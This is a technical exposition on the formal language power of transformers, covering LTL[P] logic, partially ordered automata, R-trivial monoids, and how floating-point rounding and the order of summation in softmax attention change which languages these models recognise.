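The construction so far leaves out layer normalisation. After each attention and feedforward step, the transformer subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates from each coordinate and divides the result by their standard deviation. This would change the 0s and 1s by amounts that vary between positions, because the mean depends on how many subformulas are true at each position.

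David Chiang and Peter Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, solved half of this problem by storing every value x together with its negation −x. The coordinates then add up to zero, so subtracting the mean changes nothing. The division still rescales the vector, but multiplying a layer's values by any positive number did not change their models' decisions.

In the first version of their proof, Li and Cotterell add such mirrors to the 0/1 coordinates and assert that every position then has the same mean and variance. The mean is the same, but the variance depends on how many subformulas are true. If one of two subformulas is true, the mirrored vector is (1, 0, −1, 0), with variance 1/2. If both are true, it is (1, 1, −1, −1), with variance 1. Normalisation would turn the 1 in the first vector into about 1.41 and leave the second vector unchanged.

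Coding "true" as the pair (1, −1) and "false" as the pair (−1, 1) solves this problem. Every coordinate is then 1 or −1, with half of them having each sign, so the mean is always 0 and the variance is always 1. Normalisation therefore has no effect, apart from the tiny constant that implementations add to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. That constant rescales every position equally, so the layer's learned scale factor can undo it. The rest of the construction needs only small changes. For example, a spare coordinate starts at −1 instead of 0, and an attention head that finds a match adds 2.

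Zhiyuan Li and colleagues used this coding in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) and noted that it works whether normalisation comes before or after each step. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) still uses their version. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) also keeps all its coordinates at 1 or −1, so a common variant of normalisation, which divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean, has no effect. The flaw in the original argument therefore does not affect the theorem.

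### From automata to next-token distributions

Li and Cotterell extend the lower bound to language models by starting from partially ordered automata, which never return to a state they have left and which recognise exactly the LTL[P] languages. They turn each automaton into a language model by letting its current state determine the next-symbol distribution:

| State of the automaton | Distribution over the next symbol |
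|---|---|
| Not accepting | equal probability for every symbol that has a transition |
| Accepting | the same, with the end-of-string symbol as a further option |
| Rejecting (the last symbol had no transition) | a special "unknown" symbol |

For "starts with b", b has probability 1 in the initial state. After b, the automaton is in an accepting state, where a, b and the end of the string each have probability 1/3. If the first symbol is a, the model can only output the unknown symbol.

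To build a transformer that produces these distributions, we need an LTL[P] formula for each state. The automaton is still in its initial state if no earlier symbol would have moved it out. It has entered another state q if, at some earlier position, it was in a different state and read a symbol that leads to q. It is in q now if it has entered q and has not since read a symbol that leads out of q. This last step works only because the automaton is partially ordered. If it could return to q, it might be in q now even though it had once left.

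These formulas describe the state just before the current symbol. Applying one more transition gives the state just after it and needs no further P. The compiler then assigns each state a coordinate. Exactly one of these coordinates is 1 at each position, so the output layer can act as a lookup table from states to distributions. The first prediction also needs a position, which language models usually provide by putting a beginning-of-string symbol before the text.

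The lookup table cannot always produce the intended probabilities exactly because, as *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* notes, a softmax in floating-point arithmetic cannot output every possible vector. The paper's theorem for models with a final softmax therefore treats nearby output vectors as equivalent.

Li and Cotterell conclude that language models and recognisers are equally powerful, but the correspondence with partially ordered automata holds in only one direction. A language model makes its prediction at the most recent symbol, which it can read directly. It could therefore allow the string to end only after a b, without using attention, and would then generate exactly the strings that end with b. No partially ordered automaton recognises that language. According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, Yang and co-authors later extended Li and Cotterell's characterisation to language models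 by comparing the probability distributions themselves.

### Infinite weights and hand-set parameters

The query for P contains an infinite weight, which no trained model has. The construction also multiplies ∞ by 0 at every position where ψ is true, and divides 0 by 0 whenever ψ has not yet occurred. It needs both results to be 0, but the proof's rules for infinity cover neither case. Under the more realistic rules in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, an undefined operation gives NaN ("not a number"), as does every later operation on that result, so a literal copy of the construction would fail.

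A large finite weight works instead, because the score at excluded positions only has to be low enough for its exponential to round to zero. The smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number is about 10⁻⁴⁵, and exp(−256) is about 10⁻¹¹¹, so a gap of 256 between the scores is more than enough. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) uses this gap in a 32-bit softmax that subtracts the largest score before taking exponentials. If one position's score is higher than every other by at least 256, attention returns that position's value exactly, however many other positions there are.

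Ties also arise for P, since ψ may be true at many positions. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) covers this case for a related model. Subtracting the largest score gives every top-scoring position an exponential of exactly 1, and in long enough strings the others round to zero, so attention averages equally over the tied positions. The subtraction also avoids the division of 0 by 0. If ψ has never been true, all the scores are equal, so attention averages over positions whose values are all 0 and returns 0.

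This replacement for infinity depends on rounding, because in exact arithmetic exp(−256) is positive and the excluded positions would keep a little weight. For a setting in which attention weights are not rounded, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, multiply the queries and keys by a factor that grows slowly with the size of the problem, whereas a constant is enough for the 32-bit softmax.

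The proof also departs from practice by setting every parameter by hand and choosing the network's size to suit the formula. It adds layers for each P and coordinates for each subformula, whereas a developer fixes the depth and width before training.

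## Which languages are inside the class, and how to test one

Together, the two bounds show that this transformer recognises exactly the languages definable in LTL[P]. To show that a language is inside the class, we only have to write down an LTL[P] formula that defines it. Showing that a language is outside takes more work, because failing to find a formula doesn't prove that none exists.

Much of the answer is older than transformers. Fich and Brzozowski (1980), in *Languages of R-trivial monoids*, proved that an automaton condition, an algebraic condition and a type of regular expression all describe the same class of languages. Li and Cotterell added LTL[P] to the list. For a regular language L, these four statements are equivalent:

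- Some LTL[P] formula defines L.
- The minimal automaton of L is partially ordered.
- The syntactic monoid of L is R-trivial.
- L is a left-deterministic polynomial.

### Automata that never go back

Because a partially ordered automaton never returns to a state it has left, its only cycles are loops from a state to itself.

These automata match LTL[P] because a formula Pψ can change its value only once. It is false at the start of the string, becomes true just after the first position where ψ holds, and stays true from then on. We can therefore turn any LTL[P] formula into an automaton whose state is the set of subformulas beginning with P that have become true so far. The current state and the next symbol determine which subformulas are added to the set, and none is ever removed.

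For "contains a and later b", the formula is P(b and P a). Its subformulas that begin with P are P a and the whole formula. The automaton starts with both false. The first a makes P a true, and the next b makes the whole formula true. The automaton then accepts, whatever follows. A formula with m such subformulas gives an automaton with at most 2ᵐ states.

To build language models, Li and Cotterell use the opposite translation, from a partially ordered automaton to a formula for each of its states.

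### The automaton test

A regular language is in LTL[P] exactly when its minimal automaton (the deterministic automaton with the fewest states) can never return to a state it has left. The table applies this test to the regular languages introduced earlier.

| Language | Can the minimal automaton return to a state it has left? | In LTL[P]? |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with b | No: the first symbol settles the answer for good | yes |
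| Contains a | No: the first a settles it | yes |
| Contains a and later b | No: it waits for an a, then for a b, then accepts | yes |
| Ends with b | Yes: a leaves the accepting state, b re-enters it | no |
| Contains ab adjacent, over {a, b, c} | Yes: a leaves the initial state, c re-enters it | no |
| (ab)∗ | Yes: a leaves the initial state, b re-enters it | no |
| Balanced brackets, depth at most 2 | Yes: a leaves the initial state, b re-enters it | no |
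| PARITY | Yes: one b leaves the "even" state, another re-enters it | no |

Whether "contains ab adjacent" passes the test depends on the alphabet. Over {a, b}, it is the same language as "contains a and later b", so it passes. With a third letter c, it fails, because reading ac takes the automaton out of its initial state and back again.

The test requires the minimal automaton because a larger one can contain a cycle that has no effect on which strings it accepts. For example, an automaton that alternates between two accepting states on every symbol keeps returning to states it has left. But it accepts every string, and so does an automaton with a single accepting state that loops on every symbol.

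Minimising a deterministic automaton and searching it for cycles are fast. The test can become slow if we start from a nondeterministic automaton, which may have several possible next states for the same symbol, because the equivalent deterministic automaton can be exponentially larger. *Complexity of Universality and Related Problems for Partially Ordered NFAs* (Krötzsch, Masopust and Thomazo, 2016) proves that the test is PSPACE-complete in this case, which makes it as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

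### Expressions that fix each step from the left

A monomial is a language of the form

Σ₀∗ a₁ Σ₁∗ a₂ Σ₂∗ … aₙ Σₙ∗

where each aₖ is a single symbol and each Σₖ is a subset of the alphabet. It is left-deterministic if no aₖ belongs to Σₖ₋₁, the set just before it. When we read such a string from left to right, we always know when one block ends, because the symbol that ends it cannot occur inside it. A left-deterministic polynomial is a finite union of left-deterministic monomials that have no strings in common.

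The three languages that passed the automaton test are all single monomials of this kind. Here Σ∖{a} means every symbol except a:

| Language | Left-deterministic monomial |
|---|---|
| Starts with b | ∅∗ b Σ∗ |
| Contains a | (Σ∖{a})∗ a Σ∗ |
| Contains a and later b | (Σ∖{a})∗ a (Σ∖{b})∗ b Σ∗ |

In the top row, ∅∗ contains only the empty string, so nothing can come before the b. The usual expression for "contains a", Σ∗aΣ∗, is not left-deterministic, because Σ contains a. The language still qualifies because we can rewrite the expression so that its a always matches the first a in the string. We cannot rewrite Σ∗b this way, because its b has to match the last b in the string, and any number of other b's can come before it.

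Each monomial corresponds to a path through a partially ordered automaton. The sets Σₖ are the loops along the path, and the symbols aₖ are the steps between states. A language whose automaton has several accepting paths is a union of monomials. Over {a, b, c}, for example, "contains both an a and a b" is the union of c∗a{a, c}∗bΣ∗, where a appears first, and c∗b{b, c}∗aΣ∗, where b does. *The Σ-Chain Product* (2026) breaks the path for a monomial with n steps into a chain of n + 1 two-state automata.

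Every finite language is also in the class, because a single string is a monomial in which all the sets are empty. For example, an LTL[P] formula can define the set of strings in (ab)∗ with at most 1,000 symbols, even though none can define (ab)∗ itself.

### R-trivial monoids

The algebraic description uses the syntactic monoid of a language L. Two strings are equivalent for L if replacing one with the other anywhere inside a string never changes whether that string is in L. The elements of the monoid are the resulting equivalence classes, and we multiply two classes by concatenating a string from each and taking the class of the result.

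The monoid is R-trivial if, once extending a string moves it to a different group of equivalent strings, no further extension can bring it back.

Diekert, Gastin and Kufleitner's *A Survey on Small Fragments of First-Order Logic over Finite Words* works out the monoid for "contains ab adjacent" over {a, b, c}. It has six elements, represented by the empty string, a, b, c, ba and ab. Appending a to b gives ba, and appending c to ba gives bac, which is equivalent to b because both start with b, do not end with a and do not contain ab. But b and ba are not equivalent, because appending b to ba gives bab, which contains ab, while appending b to b gives bb, which does not. The monoid is therefore not R-trivial, since b and ba are different elements that can each be reached from the other by appending letters. Over {a, b} there is no c to append, so ba cannot be turned back into b, and the monoid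 is R-trivial.

Fich and Brzozowski also gave an equation that tests for this property. A finite monoid is R-trivial exactly when there is a number K such that, for all s and t,

(st)ᴷs = (st)ᴷ

We can see why by running a partially ordered automaton on s, t, s, t and so on. It can move to a new state only a limited number of times, so eventually reading st leaves its state unchanged. From then on, s alone must also leave the state unchanged, because otherwise t would have to return the automaton to a state it had left.

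If t is empty, the equation becomes sᴷ⁺¹ = sᴷ, which is the aperiodic property of star-free languages. This gives another proof that every LTL[P] language is star-free. *A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers* (2026) uses the algebra to analyse a network's attention heads separately before combining them.

### Strings that no shallow formula can distinguish

Li and Cotterell connect LTL[P] to this equation with a lemma that is also the most direct way to exclude a language. The depth of a formula is the largest number of P's nested inside one another. Let K be at least 1, and let u, s, t and v be any strings. Then every LTL[P] formula of depth at most K has the same truth value on these two strings:

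u(st)ᴷs v and u(st)ᴷv

The longer string has one extra copy of s, just before v. The proof matches each of its other positions with the corresponding position in the shorter string and treats the two as the same position.

Next, define a series of nested blocks in the longer string. The smallest, B(K), is just the extra s. B(K−1) adds the copy of st immediately to its left, B(K−2) adds one more copy, and so on until B(0), which covers everything between u and v.

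A position n in the longer string and a position n′ in the shorter one are k-close if they carry the same symbol and are either the same position or both inside B(k). The proof shows, by induction on k, that k-close positions satisfy the same formulas of depth at most k.

When k is 0, the formula has no P and depends only on the symbol at the current position, which is the same at both positions. For larger k, suppose Pψ holds at n, where ψ has depth at most k − 1. Then ψ holds at some earlier position m. We need a position m′ before n′ that is (k−1)-close to m, because ψ will then hold at m′ by the induction hypothesis.

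- If m is outside B(k), let m′ be the same position as m. This comes before n′, because either n′ is the same position as n, or n and n′ are both in B(k) and m is to the left of that block.
- If m is inside B(k), choose m′ in the copy of st immediately to the left of B(k), at a position with the same symbol as m. There always is one, because every symbol in B(k) comes from s or t. This m′ also comes before n′.

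The same argument works from the shorter string to the longer one. The end-of-string positions count as the same position, so they are K-close, and the lemma follows.

Each P in the formula uses up one copy of st. For example, the formula P(a and P b) has depth 2 and is true if some a has a b before it. With K = 2, s = a and t = b, the strings are ababa and abab. In ababa, the last a, at position 5, has a b before it at position 4. The string abab lacks that last a, but we can match it with the a at position 3, and match the b at position 4 with the b at position 2. The formula is therefore true on both strings. With K = 1, the strings are aba and ab, which have too few copies of ab for both matches. The formula is true on aba and false on ab, which the lemma permits because the formula's depth is greater than K.

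### Five exclusions, and a sixth for free

To show that a language is outside the class, we choose u, s, t and v so that exactly one of the two strings is in the language, whatever the value of K. If a formula defined the language, setting K to at least the formula's depth would give a contradiction. In all the cases below, u is empty.

| Language | s | t | v | With the extra s | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
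| (ab)∗ | a | b | empty | (ab)ᴷa, not a member | (ab)ᴷ, a member |
| Ends with b | a | b | empty | (ab)ᴷa, not a member | (ab)ᴷ, a member |
| PARITY | b | empty | empty | bᴷ⁺¹, a member if K is odd | bᴷ, a member if K is even |
| Contains ab adjacent, over {a, b, c} | a | c | b | (ac)ᴷab, a member | (ac)ᴷb, not a member |
| aⁿbⁿ | a | empty | bᴷ | aᴷ⁺¹bᴷ, not a member | aᴷbᴷ, a member |

The strings used for (ab)∗ also show that a transformer of this kind cannot recognise the language of balanced brackets with depth at most 2. If a opens a bracket and b closes it, (ab)ᴷ is balanced, but (ab)ᴷa leaves one bracket open. The same argument rules out balanced brackets with any higher depth limit, or with no limit.

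Unlike the automaton test, the lemma does not require the language to be regular, so it can be used on aⁿbⁿ in the last row, which has no minimal finite automaton to inspect. The lemma also lets v depend on K.

The lemma guarantees that each transformer makes a mistake on some string, but gives no useful estimate of that string's length. The upper-bound proof produces a formula whose depth grows with the number of terms needed to make the softmax denominator overflow. In half precision, it takes about 1.1 trillion copies of the smallest positive number to exceed the largest finite one, even if the additions are exact. With a depth of that order, the lemma guarantees an error only on strings trillions of symbols long.

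### Why the first symbol is easier than the last

"Starts with b" and "ends with b" are mirror images, but only "starts with b" is in the class. The first symbol of a string never changes, so an automaton can record it once. The last symbol can change with every symbol read, so the automaton must be able to switch between accepting and rejecting any number of times. An LTL[P] formula can't do this because it has a fixed number of P's, each of which can change its truth value only once.

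The asymmetry is easy to see in the definition of R-trivial languages that Krötzsch and colleagues take from Fich and Brzozowski. Each prefix of a string has a set of subsequences of up to k symbols, where a subsequence keeps the order of the symbols but can skip some. A language is R-trivial if, for some k, a string's membership depends only on which of these sets occur among its prefixes.

With k = 1, each list is the set of symbols seen so far, plus the empty string. The prefixes of ab give the sets {}, {a} and {a, b}, and those of ba give {}, {b} and {a, b}, so the first symbol makes a difference. The extra prefix in aba gives {a, b} again, so ab and aba have the same lists even though they end differently.

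Larger values of k only postpone this, because once a prefix contains every possible subsequence of up to k symbols, later symbols cannot add a new one. For k = 2 and a two-letter alphabet, every string has the same subsequences of up to two symbols as some string of at most five symbols.

The asymmetry comes from the direction of the mask. *Unique Hard Attention* (2025) states the mirror image of the four-way equivalence, in which an operator F, meaning "at some later position", replaces P. The languages that F defines are the reversals of the LTL[P] languages, so their reversed automata are partially ordered and their monoids are L-trivial, the left-right mirror of R-trivial. A transformer that attended only to later positions and gave its answer just before the first symbol would recognise "ends with b" and fail on "starts with b".

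Li and Cotterell's experiments use a less extreme mirrored pair and show the same split as the theory. In one language, no b₀ comes before the first a and no b₁ comes after it. The other applies the same rule to the last a. The automaton for the first-a language needs two states and never returns to a state it has left. In the last-a language, every a might be the last one until another arrives. The lemma, with s = a and t = b₁, excludes this language because (ab₁)ᴷa is a member but (ab₁)ᴷ is not, since a b₁ follows its last a.

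### Where the class sits

Each class in the table strictly contains the one below it. The last column gives a language that is in the class but not in the next one down.

| Class | Logic | Automata | Syntactic monoid | Separating language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | monadic second-order logic | all finite automata | finite | PARITY |
| Star-free | LTL[S], or first-order logic | counter-free | aperiodic | (ab)∗ |
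| Two-variable | P and F together, or first-order logic with two variables | partially ordered, reading in both directions | in the class DA | Ends with b |
| LTL[P] | P alone, or PFO² | partially ordered | R-trivial | Starts with b |
| Piecewise testable | combinations of "contains this subsequence" | partially ordered and confluent | J-trivial | |

Formulas in the two-variable class can refer to both earlier and later positions. For example, P(b and not F true) defines "ends with b" by requiring a b with nothing after it. Diekert and colleagues prove a version of the indistinguishability lemma for DA, the algebraic counterpart of this class. Suppose a string r is repeated 2n times, and any string x whose symbols all occur in r is inserted in the middle. No two-variable formula of depth at most n can distinguish the strings with and without x, whatever comes before and after the repeated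 part. The proof needs extra copies of r on both sides of x because the formula can refer to positions in both directions, whereas the LTL[P] lemma needs them only on the left.

With r = ab and x = b, this lemma compares (ab)²ⁿ with (ab)ⁿb(ab)ⁿ. Only the first string is in (ab)∗, so (ab)∗ is outside the two-variable class. The language of strings over {a, b, c} that contain ab as adjacent letters is also outside the class. Here r = acb and x = ab, and (acb)ⁿab(acb)ⁿ contains ab while (acb)²ⁿ does not. Adding F to LTL[P] therefore lets formulas refer to the end of the string, but not test whether two symbols are adjacent.

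At the other end of the table, the piecewise testable languages depend only on which subsequences a string contains. They are exactly the languages that can be defined both with P alone and with F alone. *Partially Ordered Automata and Piecewise Testability* (2019) traces their study back to work by Imre Simon in 1972. "Starts with b" is not piecewise testable because, for any k, (ab)ᵏ and b(ab)ᵏ both contain every string of up to k symbols over {a, b} as a subsequence, but only b(ab)ᵏ starts with b.

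LTL[P,Y], which adds the operator "at the previous position" to P, does not fit into this chain. Li and Cotterell show that it defines (ab)∗, which is outside the two-variable class. But LTL[P,Y] cannot define the set of strings over {a, b, c} whose last symbol other than c is b, since any number of c's can separate that b from the end. Two variables are enough to define this language, because the condition is that some b has no a or b after it.

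## How rounding and the order of addition change the answer

The proof that these transformers stay within LTL[P] assumes that the order of terms in each attention sum does not matter. Floating-point addition rounds after every step, so the order can change the result. If attention adds its terms from left to right, a model with the same architecture can recognise languages outside LTL[P].

### Totals that stop growing

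A floating-point format has a fixed number of significant binary digits. Half precision, the older 16-bit format, has 11. It can represent every whole number up to 2,048, but only the even ones from there to 4,096. Adding 1 to 2,048 should give 2,049, which is halfway between 2,048 and 2,050. The usual rule is to round ties to the neighbour whose last significant digit (here the 11th) is 0. That neighbour is 2,048, so the addition has no effect.

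This makes addition non-associative. (2,048 + 1) + 1 is 2,048, but 2,048 + (1 + 1) is 2,050.

If we start from zero and keep adding ones, the total therefore stops growing at 2,048. *A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers* uses the general rule that with p significant digits, 2ᵖ + 1 rounds to 2ᵖ. The table applies this rule to three formats.

| Format | Significant binary digits | Where a sum of ones stalls |
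|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 8 | 256 |
| 16-bit (half precision) | 11 | 2,048 |
| 32-bit (single precision) | 24 | 16,777,216 |

Rounding can also make a total too high. In *On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers*, Park, Park and Hwang (2026) repeatedly add the next representable number above 1, which is about 1.001 in half precision. After 3,071 copies, the total reaches 4,096 and stops growing, although the exact sum is about 3,074. The total is too high because, between 2,048 and 4,096, rounding makes each addition of 1.001 increase it by 2.

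The order of the terms matters even in short sums. The exact sum of 1 + 1/1024, 1 + 2/1024 and 1 + 2/1024 is 3 + 5/1024. In half precision, we get 3 + 6/1024 if the smallest number comes first and 3 + 4/1024 if it comes last. Park and colleagues use this effect to build transformers that detect order with neither a mask nor a position encoding, which is impossible in exact arithmetic. Only the first two positions remain interchangeable, because x + y always equals y + x. For any fixed length, and inputs whose vectors are all different, these transformers can compute every function whose value stays the same when the first two vectors are swapped.

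### A stalled denominator and the LTL[P] proof

If an attention head gives every position a score of 0, every exponential is 1. When these are added from left to right in half precision, the softmax denominator stops growing at 2,048, so every weight stays at 1/2,048 however much longer the string becomes. In a string of a million symbols, all million positions have non-zero weight, and the weights add up to about 488 instead of 1.

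Li and Cotterell limit the attention span by assuming that the weights add up to at most 1. Without that assumption, the number of non-zero weights has no limit, so the proof can no longer list every possible collection of them. Neither their paper nor *A Compositional Theory* states this conclusion, which is deduced from the arithmetic.

The denominator causes no difficulty because it is a running total that never falls. It therefore cannot return to a value it has left, and LTL[P] can describe any machine with that property. The weighted sum can go up and down forever, so it can return to earlier values.

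A small model shows that this does more than break one step of a proof. It recognises (ab)∗, which is outside LTL[P]. The construction is also a deduction and comes from neither paper. It uses half precision with left-to-right addition:

1. The head in the first layer gives every position a score of 0, with the value 1 at each a and −1 at each b. Its numerator is the number of a's so far minus the number of b's so far.
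2. The feedforward network marks an error at any a where the head's output is positive, and at any b where it is not.
3. A head in the second layer also gives every position a score of 0, and has the value 1 at each error. Its output is positive if there has been an error.
4. The model accepts if there has been no error and the first head's output at the end of the string is 0.

While the string follows the pattern, the first numerator is always 0 or 1. The denominator never exceeds 2,048, so the output is either 0 or at least 1/2,048, which the feedforward network can distinguish for strings of any length. The first symbol that breaks the pattern is therefore always marked. Later marks may be wrong, but the string has already failed by that point.

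The table traces the model on abba, which has equal numbers of a's and b's but is not in the language.

| | a | b | b | a | end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a's minus b's so far | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Error here | no | no | yes | no | |
| Earlier error | no | no | no | yes | yes |

Under Li and Cotterell's rules this model fails on long strings, because the denominator eventually overflows to ∞ and all the weights become zero.

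The stall also makes the other half of the theorem easier to prove. To compute Pψ, a single head can score every position 0 and assign the value 1 wherever ψ holds. A single earlier occurrence of ψ keeps the output at 1/2,048 or more, so the two-layer repair is unnecessary. With this arithmetic, the architecture recognises every LTL[P] language and at least one language outside LTL[P].

### An attention head as a finite machine

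Any upper limit on the languages that models adding from left to right can recognise must take rounding into account. Franz Nowak, Ryan Cotterell and Reda Boumasmoud provided a method for this in *A Compositional Theory* (July 2026), which treats each attention head as a finite machine that reads the string one position at a time.

The machine's state has two running totals for every possible query q, a numerator n(q) and a denominator d(q). Both start at 0. When the machine reads a position with key k and value v, it computes the weight w = exp(score of q with k) for each q and makes two updates, rounding after each operation:

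n(q) becomes n(q) + w·v

d(q) becomes d(q) + w

The attention output at a position with query q is n(q)/d(q), or 0 if nothing precedes that position. This output uses the state before the position's own key and value are added, which matches strict future masking.

The state includes totals for every query because any query might occur later in the string. The queries and the possible values of each total are finite in number, so the states are too. If two prefixes lead to the same state, the head gives the same outputs on every continuation of them, so the state contains everything about the prefix that can affect later outputs. A running language model also stores the keys and values of all earlier positions, but that store grows with the string, and much of the information in it can no longer affect the output.

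Even for one query and one-dimensional values, a pair of half-precision totals has up to 4.3 billion possible states. This does not complicate the proofs, because the totals for one query never affect those for another, so we can analyse each pair separately.

### Building a network from small machines

The method extends the framework that *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, 2026) applies to recurrent networks. That paper also gives a case in which changing only the arithmetic changes what a model can recognise. Diagonal state-space models are recurrent networks in which each coordinate of the state has its own multiplier. If the multipliers cannot be negative, these models cannot count modulo any even number in floating-point arithmetic, but they can count modulo every even number in unsigned-integer arithmetic.

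Each sequence of one or more inputs changes a machine's state in some way. These changes form a semigroup, which is like a monoid but need not contain an identity element. We multiply two changes by making one and then the other. This operation is associative even though rounded addition is not, so algebra still applies.

The heads in one layer read the same input and do not affect each other, so their machines can run in parallel. Layers form a cascade, in which the lower machine's state helps determine the upper machine's input.

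The language "contains a and later b" needs a cascade of two latches. A latch is a bit that starts at 0 and, once set to 1, stays at 1. The symbol a sets the lower latch, and b sets the upper latch if the lower one is already set. On acb, a sets the lower latch, c does nothing and b sets the upper latch, so the machine accepts.

The wreath product is the algebraic description of a cascade. Each of its elements specifies one change to the lower machine and, for every state the lower machine might be in, one change to the upper machine. For the symbol b in this example, the entry is:

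| Machine | Change on reading b |
|---|---|
| Lower latch | none |
| Upper latch, if the lower latch is 0 | none |
| Upper latch, if the lower latch is 1 | set to 1 |

The upper machine responds to the lower machine's state from before the current symbol, again because of strict masking.

If a network recognises a language, the language's semigroup must divide the network's semigroup, which means we can obtain it by keeping some of the network's changes and then treating some of those as equal. To prove an upper bound, we therefore look for a property that every head has and that is preserved when we place machines side by side, put them in a cascade, or take a divisor. R-triviality and aperiodicity are two such properties.

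The machines a cascade can produce depend on its parts. Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved in 1965 that a cascade of simple parts can simulate any finite automaton. One kind of part is a rewritable bit, which each input sets to 0, sets to 1 or leaves unchanged. The others are groups, whose inputs only permute the states, such as a bit that flips with each input. Aperiodic machines are exactly those that can be built without groups. In 1973 Price Stiffler refined this result by showing that cascades of latches produce exactly the R-trivial machines. We can therefore study what a type of attention can do by checking whether one head can act as a latch or as a rewritable bit.

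### Sharp attention never goes back

*A Compositional Theory* first recovers the LTL[P] upper bound for a modified form of soft attention, which it calls sharp. If adding a position's weight leaves the denominator unchanged after rounding, a sharp head also skips the update to the numerator, so the position has no effect.

A sharp head cannot return to a state after leaving it. Denominators never decrease, so if the head ended in the state where it started, every denominator must have stayed the same throughout. By the definition of sharp attention, no numerator changed either, so the head never left that state. The head is therefore a partially ordered automaton, and its semigroup is R-trivial. This property carries over to the whole network, so every language the network recognises is R-trivial and belongs to LTL[P].

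In the model for (ab)∗, the denominator of the first head stops growing after 2,048 symbols. A sharp version would also stop updating the numerator at that point, so the head would give the same output at every later position.

The same freeze affects simpler tasks. A sharp head that gives every position a score of 0 cannot detect an a that comes after 2,048 b's. Giving every b a weight of zero avoids this, because the denominator then stays at 0 until the first a.

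The freeze also lets an attention head act as a latch. Suppose the denominator is 2,047 in half precision and all values are 0. An input of weight 1 raises the denominator to 2,048, and further inputs of weight 1 leave it there. An input of weight 0 changes nothing. The denominators 2,047 and 2,048 therefore represent the latch's 0 and 1.

Standard softmax attention has no rule that skips updates in this way. The paper's R-trivial bound therefore applies to a modified form of attention, and standard attention requires a separate argument.

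### Ordinary soft attention cannot count in cycles

For ordinary left-to-right soft attention, the paper proves a weaker bound: every language that such a transformer recognises without position encodings is star-free.

The argument relies on rounded addition preserving order. If x is at most y, then the rounded value of x + c is at most the rounded value of y + c. Rounding can make the two results equal but can never reverse their order.

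When a head reads the same string repeatedly, each repetition applies the same function f to a numerator. If f raises the numerator from x to f(x), the next repetition cannot lower it, because f preserves order and so x < f(x) implies f(x) ≤ f(f(x)). Likewise, if the first repetition lowers the numerator, later ones cannot raise it. The denominators never decrease. Since there are finitely many numbers, the numerators and denominators all eventually stop changing. Repeating any string therefore eventually has no further effect, which is the definition of aperiodic.

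To recognise PARITY, a transformer would need a bit that flips at each b. One b would have to move a low number to a high one and the next would have to move it back, but no order-preserving change can do both. Adding heads, layers or width does not help, because combining aperiodic machines never produces a flip.

Zhiyuan Li and colleagues had already used the idea that rounded sums preserve order in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. They used it to show that left-to-right addition with rounding cannot count modulo any number, as a step towards bounding constant-precision transformers by the circuit class AC0.

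A running total can still return to an earlier value when the inputs vary. In the model for (ab)∗, the numerator alternates between 0 and 1 because a adds 1 and b subtracts 1. The string ab as a whole leaves the numerator unchanged, so repeating ab causes no cycle.

### Overwriting one stored bit

The paper's proof that the star-free bound is tight requires an attention head that acts as a rewritable bit. The paper constructs this head by using large numbers to erase small ones.

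In half precision, the head stores the bit as 0 or 1 in its numerator. Each input has a weight of 1 and a value of 0, 1, 4,096 or −4,096. The table shows how sequences of these inputs change the bit.

| Operation | Values of the inputs | Starting from 0 | Starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Write 0 | 4,096, then −4,096 | 4,096, then 0 | 4,096, then 0 |
| Write 1 | 4,096, then −4,096, then 1 | 4,096, then 0, then 1 | 4,096, then 0, then 1 |

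The first step of each write erases the old bit. If the bit is 1, adding 4,096 gives 4,097, which rounds to 4,096. Subtracting 4,096 then leaves 0, whether the bit was 0 or 1.

The denominator has stalled throughout, so the head can write 0, then 1, then 0 again and return to exactly the same state. A sharp head would skip all these updates. The paper's proof uses a stalled denominator of 2ᵖ⁺², which is 8,192 in half precision. A head that starts from zero cannot reach that value with weights of 1, because its denominator stops at 2,048. The construction works equally well at 2,048, so the result still holds.

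### The free-wiring assumption

Since every star-free language has an automaton built from rewritable bits, the paper concludes that ordinary soft attention can recognise all the star-free languages, which makes its upper bound tight. It makes the same claim for sharp attention and the R-trivial languages. Both claims depend on what it calls free wiring, the assumption that the functions that produce keys, queries and values, and those that connect one layer to the next, can be any functions between the relevant finite sets.

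A real transformer is more restricted, because it has to use matrix products, dot-product scores and layer normalisation.

Part of the assumption is mild, because Park and colleagues prove that a wide enough stack of floating-point transformer layers can compute any function of the vector at a single position. A network could use such layers to prepare whatever keys and values the next head needs. Their model does, however, omit layer normalisation.

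Timing is a harder problem, because writing a bit takes two or three inputs in a row, but each symbol gives a head only one key and one value. The algebra treats a sequence of inputs as a single change, so it does not capture this difference. The paper does not show how a single symbol *a* could make a head add 4,096 and then subtract it before the next symbol arrives. Free wiring lets the network choose any value for each position, but not two values for one position in the same head.

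The exact class therefore remains open for ordinary dot-product models with left-to-right addition. It lies within the star-free languages and, by the constructions above, contains all of LTL[P] and (ab)∗. One natural test is the language over {a, b, c} in which the last symbol other than c is b. A single rewritable bit would be enough to recognise it if one symbol could write that bit.

### Adding from right to left

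Reversing the order in which a head adds its terms changes which positions are dropped by rounding. If a sharp head in half precision gives every position a score of 0, it uses only the first 2,048 positions when adding from left to right, and only the most recent 2,048 when adding from right to left.

*A Compositional Theory* says that reversing the order of addition would replace the R-trivial bound with its mirror image, L-trivial. This is correct for a single layer, because the head then processes the string backwards and recognises the reversals of the languages it recognised before.

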